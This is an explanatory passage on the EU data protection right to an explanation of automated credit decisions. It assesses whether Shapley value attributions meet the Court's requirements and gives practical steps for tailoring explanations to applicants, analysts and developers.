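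The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation must enable the customer to understand which of her personal data the company used, and help her express her view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used the data.

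Shapley values do not appear in the judgment, so applying it to them requires interpretation. They would be more informative than the statement about equal weighting. In a linear model where two features both have a weight of 2, a feature at its average gets an attribution of 0, while one that is 5 below its average gets −10. Equal weights therefore do not show which feature lowered the score, but attributions do. They still seem insufficient on their own:

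| Requirement | What a list of Shapley values provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the company used | The input features, if the list is complete | Any data hidden by a top-five chart |
| The procedure and principles applied | A division of the score relative to a background | How the data produce a score, and the score a decision |
| A concise and intelligible form | This, if the entries are few and have clear names and units | Evidence that customers understand it |
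| Help in contesting the decision | Some idea of which entries to check first | Whether the data or the decision is wrong |

The Court suggested that telling the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and Shapley values do not provide it. The Court left the national court free to accept this format but did not require it.

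A company also cannot refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the competing interests. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, so a bank should avoid using a real, identifiable customer as the baseline in an explanation it sends out.

### Matching the format to the decision

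1. Write down the decision that the recipient has to make and the options they have. A rejected applicant can change some facts, correct wrong data or contest the result. A fraud analyst can accept or override the score.
2. Choose information that bears on that decision. Give the applicant the data used, a plain account of how the bank reached its decision, and sufficient changes to features that they can alter. Give the analyst a warning if the case is unusual, followed by the largest attributions. A developer looking for a fault needs the complete list and the main interactions.
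3. Begin with one sentence on the main finding or the action to take. Then show up to about eight entries in words that the recipient already knows, with the number of hidden entries and their positive and negative totals.
4. Run the network on every change that the explanation proposes, and compare every number in the text with the original output.
5. Show a draft to several people like the recipient and ask what they would do next. Include a question that the explanation cannot answer, and revise the draft if they answer it anyway.
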